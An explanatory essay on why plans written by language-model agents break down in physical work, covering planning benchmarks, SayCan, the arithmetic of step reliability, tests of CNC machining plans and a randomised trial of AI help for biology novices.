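# Why plans written by language-model agents break when they meet the physical world

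## What a written plan leaves out

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write instructions for almost any practical job, including machining a bracket, sending a robot across a room, stocking a shop and opening a café. Many of these instructions fail when a person or a machine tries to follow them. Some of the reasons are old. AI researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about what a plan is good for, and several of their points apply with little change to the models of 2026.

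Engineers now use "agent" to mean a language model running in a loop with tools. The model gets a goal, calls a tool (a web search, a payment form, a robot's gripper), reads the result, chooses its next call, and repeats this until it stops. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for a wheeled robot with an arm. Its main model has only four tools: one performs a single action, one returns a snapshot of where objects are, one lists recent events, and one records the model's reasoning.

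A plan is an ordered set of steps that should bring about a stated result. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give a toy example in which a package gets from Paris to London by being loaded, driven and unloaded. In formal planning puzzles of this sort, a file lists every object, every permitted action and the conditions under which each action works. Corrêa and colleagues set 360 new puzzles and checked the answers with validation software. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-3.5, a few years older, had solved none. Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps.

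When the planning file states every condition, writing a valid plan is no longer the main obstacle. But in the plan, the truck reaches London because the file declares London connected to the city where the truck starts. The file leaves out that a real haulier has to book a Channel crossing and clear customs.

### One errand, four kinds of gap

Suppose a tenant asks an agent how to replace the dead bulb in the stairwell of a block of flats. A reasonable answer has six steps: take a new bulb from the kitchen cupboard, carry the stepladder to the stairwell, switch off the light, unscrew the old bulb, screw in the new one, and switch the light on.

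A written plan for changing a stairwell bulb can be correct and still leave out conditions its steps depend on. There has to be a bulb in the cupboard with the right fitting. The ladder has to be tall enough for the tenant to reach the lamp, and it needs level ground, which a staircase may not offer. A dead bulb looks the same whether the switch is on or off, so the tenant can't tell by looking whether the socket is live. Unscrewing a stuck bulb takes a feel for how hard one can twist before the glass breaks. The stairwell also probably belongs to the landlord, who may not allow tenants to work on the lights.

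These problems fall into four kinds. The feel for the stuck bulb is missing practical knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing and seldom write down. The live socket is a case of missing or noisy observation, where whoever is acting cannot see the state of things or sees it wrongly. The short ladder is a case of limited means of action, as are a gripper that cannot turn and a software command that does not exist. The landlord's rule is institutional friction, meaning delay or refusal caused by laws, permits, identity checks, contracts and office procedure.

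These kinds of failure overlap. An empty cupboard is a failure of observation if nobody looked, and a failure of means if the shop is shut. Sorting failures is still useful because they have different remedies. A better model may well write a plan that accounts for stuck bulbs, but the plan can still fail because the ladder is too short or the landlord is slow to answer.

Agre and Chapman (1988) argued in *What are plans for?* that writing a longer plan cannot work in general, because no planner could spell out every detail of a realistic activity. A planner therefore needs some idea of which details the follower will fill in. When a plan is used as a program, the follower performs each step mechanically and hands control back when it gets stuck. They contrasted this with a plan used as communication, which the follower treats as one resource among several while deciding, moment by moment,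 what to do. Their example is someone walking into the kitchen for a pen. The kitchen door may turn out to be closed, or there may be a pen on a desk just outside it. The mechanical follower needs an instruction for each case, and the second is harder to provide for because the pen doesn't block the way as a closed door does.

A few years earlier, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had made a stronger claim in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), that plans are "inherently vague" and do not determine what people actually do. Suchman contrasts two kinds of navigator. The European plots a course and works to stay on it. The Trukese navigator, from the Pacific islands now called Chuuk, starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves, tide and stars, and can point to the goal at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman argues that all purposeful action is fundamentally like the Trukese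 navigator's, whether or not people use charts.

One need not go that far to accept that nobody can judge whether a plan is complete without knowing who or what will carry it out. The six lines about the bulb are enough for a caretaker but nearly useless to a robot arm. However, Agre and Chapman were criticizing designs that paired a sophisticated planner with a simple executor. In the robot of Lima and colleagues, one language model does both jobs, so it can reinterpret its own plan at every step. That answers much of the 1988 complaint, provided the model receives the facts it needs to reinterpret the plan.

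### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop execution means carrying out every step as written, without checking results along the way. A tenant changing a bulb this way would screw in the new one, flip the switch and leave even if the light didn't come on. Closed-loop execution means checking the result of each step and adjusting the next ones accordingly.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has tested language models both ways on robots. In one of the tasks that Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, describe, the model gets a map of an L-shaped hallway and no camera, and has to commit the whole sequence of movement commands for a four-legged robot in one go. In another, the model orders a turn, looks at the next camera frame, and has to notice that the robot has not turned far enough and correct it. Models were improving quickly in July 2026 but still failed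 at tasks that needed long open-loop plans. (Scores also depended heavily on the control interface, the kind of command a model may give the robot.)

Feeding observations back to the model during a task brings its own difficulties. Lima and colleagues instruct their model to treat each snapshot of the scene as out of date once the robot moves or a person steps in. Snapshots also omit some facts, such as whether the gripper is holding anything, which no sensor reports and the model must track itself. When a skill fails, the software returns a short error message, because without one the model may invent a plausible but false cause. Occasionally the model explained how to do a feasible task but then did not move the robot, so the team added a second model to read the log and ask the first to continue. Even with these measures, the experiments showed what the paper calls "substantial fragility",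 including instruction-following errors and high sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

Checking after each step has limits too. Agre and Chapman compared replanning only after a breakdown to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction. A check can detect only the problems it tests for, so the tenant who tests whether the new bulb lights up won't learn whether the ladder is slipping.

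### SayCan, an early attempt at a remedy

Work on language models as planners for robots goes back to about 2020, when a researcher fine-tuned GPT-2, a small predecessor of today's models, to turn a task directive into a sequence of actions. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google built SayCan, the best-known early system on a real robot, and described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). SayCan is dated now, but it separated two questions that planners still need to keep separate: whether a step would help with the task, and whether the robot can do it in its current surroundings.

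The trouble it addressed was advice that suited no robot in particular. Told of a spilled drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner in a room that had none. Asked how a robot would bring someone an apple, it might propose a trip to the shop. SayCan restricted the model to a fixed menu of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". The language model scored each skill by how likely its description was as the next step, given the instruction. A second network, which had learned from practice attempts, estimated from the robot's current situation the chance that the skill would succeed. The rule was to multiply the two numbers and carry out the skill with the highest product:

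score = (usefulness according to the language model) × (estimated chance of success here)

SayCan multiplies the language model's score for each skill by the skill's chance of success. In an invented example, a robot faces a spill with no sponge in view, and the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. On those scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge it can't see. If the chance of success is 0.1 for picking up and 0.9 for finding, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. After each skill, SayCan adds that skill to the record and scores the menu again, until "done" scores highest.

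Ahn and colleagues tested a robot on 101 instructions and had human raters judge the plan and its execution separately. In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been learned, the plan was right 84% of the time and the robot completed the job 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, a drop of 3 points for planning and 14 for execution. The gap was widest in a side experiment with drawers, where the plans for all 21 requests were correct but the robot carried out only a third of them.

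Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. But SayCan used the estimates only to choose a skill, so it could not easily react when a skill with a high estimate failed. Later systems fed the results of actions back to the language model, and many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, expects general models to use robots as tools, much as they already use computers, though delay between commands and uneven reliability are still obstacles.

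### The arithmetic of long plans

A plan can fail even when each of its steps is dependable, as engineers learned from machines with many parts. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed despite high-quality components, and the mathematician Robert Lusser worked out why. If a system needs every part to work, and the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities.

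The same rule applies to steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then all *t* steps succeed with probability *p* to the power *t*. A twenty-step plan succeeds about 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 82% of the time at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which a plan's chance of success falls to one half as ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is about 14 steps at 95% and 69 at 99%, so a gain of four percentage points per step allows a plan about five times as long.

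Repair changes the picture nearly as much. Suppose the agent notices 80% of failures and retries each of those once. A step then succeeds if it works the first time, or if it fails, someone notices, and the second try works:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

Twenty such steps succeed together about 79% of the time, close to what 99% steps achieve with no repair. The benefit depends on how many failures the agent notices:

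| Success per step | No repair | Half of failures caught | 80% caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |

*Chance that a 20-step plan succeeds, with one retry for each failure caught and every failure independent.*

These calculations assume that steps fail independently, but in a real job failures often share a cause. If the robot's map is wrong in 5% of runs, making every step fail, and every step works in the other 95%, each step still has a 95% success rate, but the twenty-step plan now succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. Retries don't help, because the map is still wrong the second time. Reliability engineers call this common-mode failure. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page in the software maker's manual, gives the general result that when failures share a cause, a chain of parts is more reliable than the product rule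 predicts and a backup is less reliable.

The rule also assumes that the success rate per step is constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, naming one word per turn, and asking for a running total. The models therefore had the whole plan and all the knowledge they needed. Most of them got the first step right almost every time, but the best of that group, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant 99% success rate per step would have kept it above 50% until turn 69. Part of the reason was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in the record, later accuracy dropped further. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. That is real progress, but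 a mistake in this task changes only the text. A robot that bumps the table moves the objects its later steps depend on, however well it reasons.

Evidence on whole tasks comes mainly from software, where METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has run agents repeatedly on tasks of known length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human. Ord abandoned this proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis suggested that the risk falls as the task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since proved that success rates plotted against task length cannot show which view is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve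 as a risk that falls during each task.

Repeated runs of an agent on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong". In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, whereas independence would predict about 60%. An agent that succeeds half the time overall therefore often succeeds nearly always at some tasks and fails nearly always at others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists factors that runs may share, including the prompt template and the difficulty of the task.

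These are software tasks, and attempts at a whole task are not the same as steps within one. Still, the results give reason to distrust the jump from 36% to 79% in the table, which depends entirely on second tries having the same chance of success as the first. For example, a tenant whose bulb has the wrong fitting needs a different bulb, because trying the same one again will fail every time.

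## Writing a plan that a machinist could follow

Machinists often can't redo a bad cut, because they make parts by cutting metal away and can't put it back. They therefore have to fix most mistakes in the plan before the machine starts. That makes the plan worth testing by itself, and several engineers have tested plans written by language models this way.

Machinists do most of their cutting on a lathe or a mill. A lathe spins the workpiece against a tool that does not rotate, which produces round shapes such as shafts and screws. A mill spins the tool and moves it over a clamped workpiece, which produces flat faces, pockets and holes. Many lathes and mills are CNC (computer numerical control) machines, which follow a program of coordinates called G-code.

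### What the plan has to settle

A machining plan must specify the stock, the clamping, the order of operations, the tools, the reference point and the clearance. The stock, which is the raw bar or block, must be larger than the finished part, partly to leave material to grip. The clamping must hold the piece still against the force of the cutter without covering the areas that need cutting. Most parts must be clamped more than once because a tool can seldom reach every side from one direction.

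Order matters because each cut changes what is left for the next. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CNCGEN*, give the example of two overlapping pockets, where milling one removes some of the metal the plan had assigned to the other. But even the right steps in the right order can produce the wrong part if the tool's paths don't account for earlier cuts. The researchers trained a neural network to choose the operations and draw the tool's path for each. When they denied the path-drawing part access to the record of earlier cuts, the network still chose nearly the same order of operations, but it became much worse at removing the right metal.

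A round cutter 6 mm wide cannot leave an inside corner with a radius below 3 mm, so a machinist looks for the tightest corner before choosing a cutter. The reference point, which the machine treats as zero, should lie on a surface that the machinist has already cut, because the raw end of a bar is uneven and an error in the reference point shifts every later feature by the same amount.

Clearance is room for the tool and for whatever holds it. A cutter sits in a much wider holder, which can hit the part before the cutter reaches its target. *MillBill* (2026), which describes a machining agent, gives a simple test for this. The agent's holder is 40 mm wide, so with a 6 mm cutter it extends 17 mm past the cutter on every side. Any wall within 17 mm of the target blocks the cut if its height above the target is greater than the length of cutter projecting from the holder.

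### One brass part, April 2025

Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket-engine parts, tested the leading models of the day in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025). He gave them a picture of a brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a CNC lathe and a CNC mill. The part, which most machinists in a prototype shop would call routine, is about 3/16 inch (4.8 mm) across and more than ten times as long, with fine threads, two milled flats and some small holes.

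Most of the models could not identify the part's features correctly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic missed the flats or the holes, or described holes that did not exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, identifying most of the main features in roughly a quarter of its attempts, but it always missed the small radius at the corners of the flats, which determines which cutter to use. A plan based on a misread part is useless even if its reasoning is sound, so Karvonen judged physical reasoning only on Gemini's plans. Those plans were full of errors even when the description of the part was roughly right.

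The worst was probably vibration. A lathe tool presses sideways on the metal, and a bar that the machine grips at one end bends away from the tool like a diving board. The tool then cuts too little near the free end, and the part springs back thicker than the drawing allows. The bar can also start to oscillate, leaving ripples that shake the tool on its next turn around. Machinists call this chatter. Standard beam theory gives the bending as

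deflection = 64 *F L*³ / (3π *E d*⁴)

where *F* is the sideways force, *L* the free length, *d* the diameter and *E* the stiffness of the material. For a brass bar 3/16 inch thick that sticks out ten times its own width, a push of 10 newtons (the weight of a litre of water) moves the tip by about 0.14 mm, which is enough to ruin many precision parts. If the bar stuck out only three times its width, the same push would move it 0.004 mm.

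Karvonen's rule of thumb is also that a machinist starts to take special care at a ratio of three to one. Gemini consistently failed to mention the danger. When Karvonen raised it, Gemini suggested a tailstock, which supports the bar by pressing a point into its free end. That is the usual advice for long parts, but this part has little room for the point, and the pressure can bow soft brass.

Gemini also made a mistake in how it clamped the part. It often proposed a collet block, a square housing with a sleeve inside that grips a round bar. A machinist can set the block in a vise, work on one side of the bar, then turn the block a quarter turn to work on the next side. Gemini's plan gripped one end of the part, milled the flats and drilled the holes at the other end, then turned the block to drill a hole at right angles to them. But that last hole belongs in the gripped end, which the block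 covers however it is turned. The machinist has to take the part out and grip it somewhere else, which means setting the reference point again and keeping the jaws off the fragile threads.

Karvonen's remedy for the vibration is to start, as machinists do, with a bar 3/4 inch thick, four times the finished diameter, and cut it to size in one deep pass. The tool works from the free end towards the grip, so the metal between the cut and the grip is still at full thickness. A length that is ten times 3/16 inch is only two and a half times 3/4 inch, and by the formula above the thick bar bends 256 times less. The usual textbook advice is to take several light passes, which on this part would leave the whole length thin before the final pass. Mentors taught Karvonen the deep-pass method, and Gemini never proposed it.

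The plans also contained smaller mistakes of the same sort. Some put the reference point on the raw end of the bar. Others called for a spot drill (a short, stiff drill that starts a hole) so wide that it would hit a neighbouring shoulder before its tip was properly in the metal.

These findings rest on one expert's judgement of one part. Karvonen chose the part, wrote the reference answer and graded the plans by reading them. Another machinist might hold the piece differently or trust a tailstock more, but the blocked clamp is an error regardless of preference, because a drill cannot pass through a steel block. The models tested are also long out of date. Karvonen has kept trying newer ones on the same part and in 2026 still saw little or no progress in spatial reasoning, even from Claude Fable 5, although models had become better at identifying the part's features.

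### Tacit knowledge

Karvonen blames much of this on tacit knowledge, skill that people use and pass on by practice but seldom write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he observed that cyclists keep their balance by steering along curves that obey a simple formula, yet hardly any rider knows the formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. His summary of the point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell", is still quoted.

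People now use the term for two rather different things. Some skill really does resist words, such as the feel for a stuck light bulb, or for a step in a metal surface too small to see. The deep single cut does not resist words at all, and Karvonen explains it in a few sentences. It stays out of the books mainly because showing an apprentice is quicker than writing down every consideration behind every set-up. A note in the prompt could give a model the deep cut, whereas the feel of a surface needs a sensor, or a person with fingers. (Whether developers can collect enough of either kind to train on is a separate argument.)

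### The plan-breaking error

One expert reading plans cannot easily say how close a model came. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy (2026), a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, tried to measure this over a weekend. The test uses two parts, both made on a lathe. A model receives an engineering drawing and must return its operations in a fixed format, with fields for details such as the tool and the start and end positions. A program then applies 30 to 50 pass/fail checks to each answer, including whether the rough cuts come before the finishing cuts and whether each finishing cut ends within the tolerance on the drawing. The score is the percentage of checks passed.

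The models' plans showed a good deal of machining knowledge. They mostly put the operations in the right order. When Andy offered a bar that was big enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for gripping it and cutting it off, every model rejected it every time. The models usually aimed for the middle of the tolerance on finishing cuts. They also withdrew the supporting tailstock before cutting the part free, so that the part wouldn't get trapped. One drawing had an oddly labelled and unusually shallow centre hole, which Gemini planned as drawn but flagged for the designer.

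The models' mistakes tended to involve what a later step would need. To cut a finished part cleanly off the bar, the machinist has to turn the outside diameter at least 2 mm beyond the part's end, and most models left this out more than half the time. They sometimes mixed up two diameters on the drawing. They also omitted steps they had used correctly elsewhere, such as resetting the position readout after trimming the end of the bar.

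A forgotten reset puts every later dimension in the wrong place. It is a plan-breaking error, one that makes the finished result unusable however good the other steps are. A plan that scores 95% on 40 checks has failed two of them, and the score doesn't show whether those two matter. Some errors are harmless. Andy mentions a four-jaw chuck used where three jaws would do, which only takes longer to set up, and a missing rough cut where there was little metal to remove. More often, Andy found, the missing 5% included at least one error that would scrap the part, so most plans that scored below 100% were unusable.

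If a model passed each of 40 checks 95% of the time and its failures were independent, only 13% of its plans would pass all 40. The failures were not independent, because a missing support made several later checks fail at once, so perfect plans should be more common than that. A model that learns to add the support every time should raise its share of perfect plans by several percentage points.

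No run produced a fully working plan for the more complex second part. Models left out operations more often than on the first part, and they commonly confused the part's 12 mm diameter with its 8 mm one. Many runs gave no answer that the program could score because the model got lost in long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially prone to this. Since these runs delivered no plan, they give little evidence of how well the models can plan machining.

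Andy also let the models review their own answers before submitting them, with no guidance, one line of guidance, or twenty lines of hints about common mistakes, but scores did not improve. This is a little surprising if the models had simply forgotten steps they knew, since the hints should have reminded them. Rereading a plan is still open-loop work, because it gives the model no measurement of the metal.

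The test is limited too, because its checks encode one engineer's way of making each part. Leaving out the tailstock counted as an error on Andy's lathe parts, but using one was the error on Karvonen's brass part. A plan built around the deep single cut might well lose marks for skipping the rough cuts. Fixed checks suit ordinary parts, where shops broadly agree on method, but they could penalize the departures from the textbook that an experienced machinist would make.

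### Reading a drawing

Some of the errors in both tests began with misreading the part. Jian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on a larger scale in *FORGE*, which gave 18 models multiple-choice questions about real screws, nuts, connectors and fixtures. The models had to find the item that did not belong in a batch, find the one that did not fit an assembly, and classify surface damage. A shop needs to catch both the wrong kind of part and the wrong size of the right kind, and the models were better at catching the wrong kind.

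Gemini 3 Flash matched labels to positions in a photograph 98.9% of the time, so finding things in the picture was not the main trouble. In another trial, the models used a written parts list to work out which part was missing from the photograph. Four of the five models got 75% to 91% of the cases right overall, but all five scored only 23% to 60% when the missing part was a flat washer. They could tell that a washer was missing but not which of two washers it was. Jian and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is knowledge of manufacturing. That may be right, but the models could also have trouble seeing fine detail, since a model can point to a washer correctly and still fail to see how it differs from the one beside it. The models did by far the worst on surface damage. Random guessing would score 20%, no model passed 29% unaided, and the best reached 47% after seeing two solved examples.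 The newest models in the study belong to the generation of GPT-5.2, which several later ones have overtaken.

AI models have improved very fast at reconstructing parts in design software. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark introduced in May, uses 17,900 short programs that each build an industrial part such as a gear, a spring or a bracket. One task shows a model four views of a part and asks for a program that builds it. The main measure divides the volume the two shapes share by the total volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. The other tasks are answering questions about the pictures, answering questions about the programs, and editing a program on instruction. In May, models often got the outline right but the detail wrong, for example by replacing a twisted shape with a straight one.

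OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a BenchCAD score of 95.9% for the model, compared with 83.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not specify which of the four tasks the figure covers. A newer version of the benchmark includes assemblies, engineering drawings and circuit boards, and scores on it are also rising. Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, reports 0.835 for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, nearly double the 0.444 of Fable 5.1.

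A high score of this kind is good evidence that a model can work out a part's shape and dimensions, which most models failed to do in April 2025, but not that it could make the part. A design program can create a sealed cavity inside a solid block with one subtraction, but no milling cutter can reach inside to cut it. Designing the part this way also doesn't require choosing stock or a clamp, keeping the tool from hitting anything, or ordering the cuts so that the metal stays stiff.

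### Cutting metal in simulation

*MillBill*, from November 2026, comes closer because it requires the whole G-code program and then simulates the cutting. Its 100 parts come from a public library, and 90 of them need more than one set-up. The score is the share of the part's surface that ends up within 0.1 mm of the design. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received the design files, the stock, the material and a list of tools. They wrote their own geometry code, with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on their programs.

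The Astra agent left 94.3% of the surface within tolerance on average, and the Opus agent 83.0%. A small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 7.9% on the parts where it produced a usable program, which is worse than leaving the stock uncut. The same model reached 97.4% inside the *MillBill* system, where it chooses operations, tools and cutting speeds while ordinary software computes every movement, simulates the result and reports the errors. The language model contributed little to that score, since the software's built-in standard plan reached 97.0% with the model switched off.

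An average share of surface has the same weakness as an average share of checks. The scores for individual parts give a different picture:

| System | Average surface within 0.1 mm | Parts at 100.0% | Parts below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 1 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Agent on GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 29 of 99 | 18 of 99 |
| Agent on Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 14 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

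*Counted from the scores for each part in MillBill; one Astra program could not be scored.*

Astra has the lower average but finished far more parts without a measurable flaw. A minority of parts that went badly wrong lowered its average, including one where only 1.1% of the surface was correct. A shortfall of half a percent may not matter if it is a little spare metal in a corner that another pass could remove. But a gouge, where the tool has cut into the part itself, is permanent, and the Astra agent gouged 1.5% of the surface on average.

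Most of Astra's errors were more than small inaccuracies, since widening the tolerance fivefold, to 0.5 mm, raised its score only from 94.3% to 95.6%. According to *MillBill*, the agents erred mainly in converting coordinates for set-ups that approach the part from the side, and in allowing for the size of the tool. A simulator can catch both kinds of mistake. In the MillBill system, where the software and the model correct the plan after each simulated cut, the score rose from 95.6% after one build to 97.4% after three.

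The simulator cannot catch everything that went wrong with the brass part. It does not model clamps, bending, vibration or tool wear. A program that cut a slender bar in light passes would get full marks even though a real bar would spring out of shape, and a program that drilled through the clamp would lose no marks.

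## Giving instructions for laboratory work

None of those machining tests involved cutting metal. In biology, researchers have tested physical work by giving beginners a working laboratory and a language model to advise them, then measuring what they produced. The largest such study found signs that models helped with individual tasks, but detected no benefit for the whole job.

### Why a correct protocol can fail

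A laboratory protocol, like a recipe, lists quantities, times and temperatures. Its writer assumes that the reader has already mastered the basic movements, such as those for using a micropipette, a hand-held tool that measures out drops as small as a millionth of a litre. If a beginner releases the plunger too fast, air goes in with the liquid and the drop comes out too small, even though the volume setting is right.

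Contamination is harder to notice. Cells in a dish have no immune system, so a few bacteria from a glove or the rim of a bottle can overrun them. The dish may look normal for a day or more, and by then nobody can tell which movement let the bacteria in.

A protocol can give only a rough time for moving living cells to a fresh dish, because the right moment depends on how crowded they are, and that depends on how many survived the last move. An experienced biologist can judge this quickly through a microscope, but an instruction to continue if the cells look healthy is little help to a beginner who has never seen healthy cells beside dying ones.

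Much of the knowledge needed for laboratory work is tacit. Closed-loop execution helps less than one might hope, because people can correct a step only if they can see that it went wrong.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The motive was partly the worry among governments and AI companies that models could help untrained people misuse biology. The organisers used low-risk materials.

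The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models. Everyone first had four hours of training in using the models.

Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to find a procedure, work out which equipment it needed, and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

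There were five tasks: pipetting accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The main measure was how many people completed all three middle tasks, which the researchers called the core. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about two and a half, or anything in between.

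Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

*Share of participants who completed each task.*

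The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models completed this task, compared with 63% of those without. The difference among these people was statistically significant, but the researchers did not adjust for having made several comparisons. They also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

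The trial was too small to settle the main question. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have done better than the internet group. The result is therefore decent evidence that models did not provide a very large benefit in mid-2025, but weak evidence that they provided none.

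The same people also tended to succeed at more than one task. If success on the three core tasks were independent, about 2% of people with models and 1% of those without would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because people could attempt the virus task only after they had kept cells alive. Aptitude probably explains some of the rest. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully, but heavier use of the models was not clearly linked to success.

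Surprisingly, growing cells proved easier than assembling DNA. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Few people in either group managed to assemble the DNA, even though that task begins with a lot of planning at a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful.

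### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 participants with models as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 went on to succeed, so poor manual technique looked like the main obstacle.

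But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues counted again, this time by what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 77 people, 17 never requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

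So more people failed because they lacked a workable plan than failed while carrying one out. The transcripts showed that models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed models recommending the wrong sequences and materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no better at requesting the right ones. A trained biologist might have spotted the bad advice, but most of these participants had no reason to doubt it.

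If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan by themselves were likely more capable than the rest. Manual skill still mattered a great deal, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

The participants could use any model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. These models are now roughly a year and a half old, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The newer models also handle poorly written questions better. That should help beginners, but only another trial could show by how much. Active Site intends to repeat the study. In a METR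 article (2026), one of the trial's senior authors proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### Why written tests gave a different answer

Before the trial, written tests had suggested that models would help a lot. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology questions at a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, their average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The overall gain was more than threefold, which is above the upper end of the bench trial's confidence interval.

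These results are compatible because o3's score compares a model with experts, while the trial compares beginners who have a model with beginners who have the rest of the internet. A model can outscore a virologist and still add little to what a good video offers. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if beginners most need to see physical technique, such as how someone holds a pipette.

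In a written test, an expert has also already decided which details matter and put them in the right technical terms. Beginners at the bench have to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and then judge whether the model's answer makes sense. A photograph could replace some of that description, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one. During the study, participants with access came to think the models less helpful, while those without it grew more confident that a model would have helped.

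Finally, a written test gives credit for each right answer, but in the DNA task a single wrong piece made the whole plan fail, because both finished products had to match their targets almost exactly.

### Letting the model see the results

Models look much better when they can revise a protocol after each experiment. In December 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a standard protocol for cloning, a way of assembling and copying DNA. Human scientists did all the lab work, testing each protocol GPT-5 suggested and giving it the results so that it could propose another version (Axios, *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, 2025). After several rounds, the protocol was 79 times as efficient as the original.

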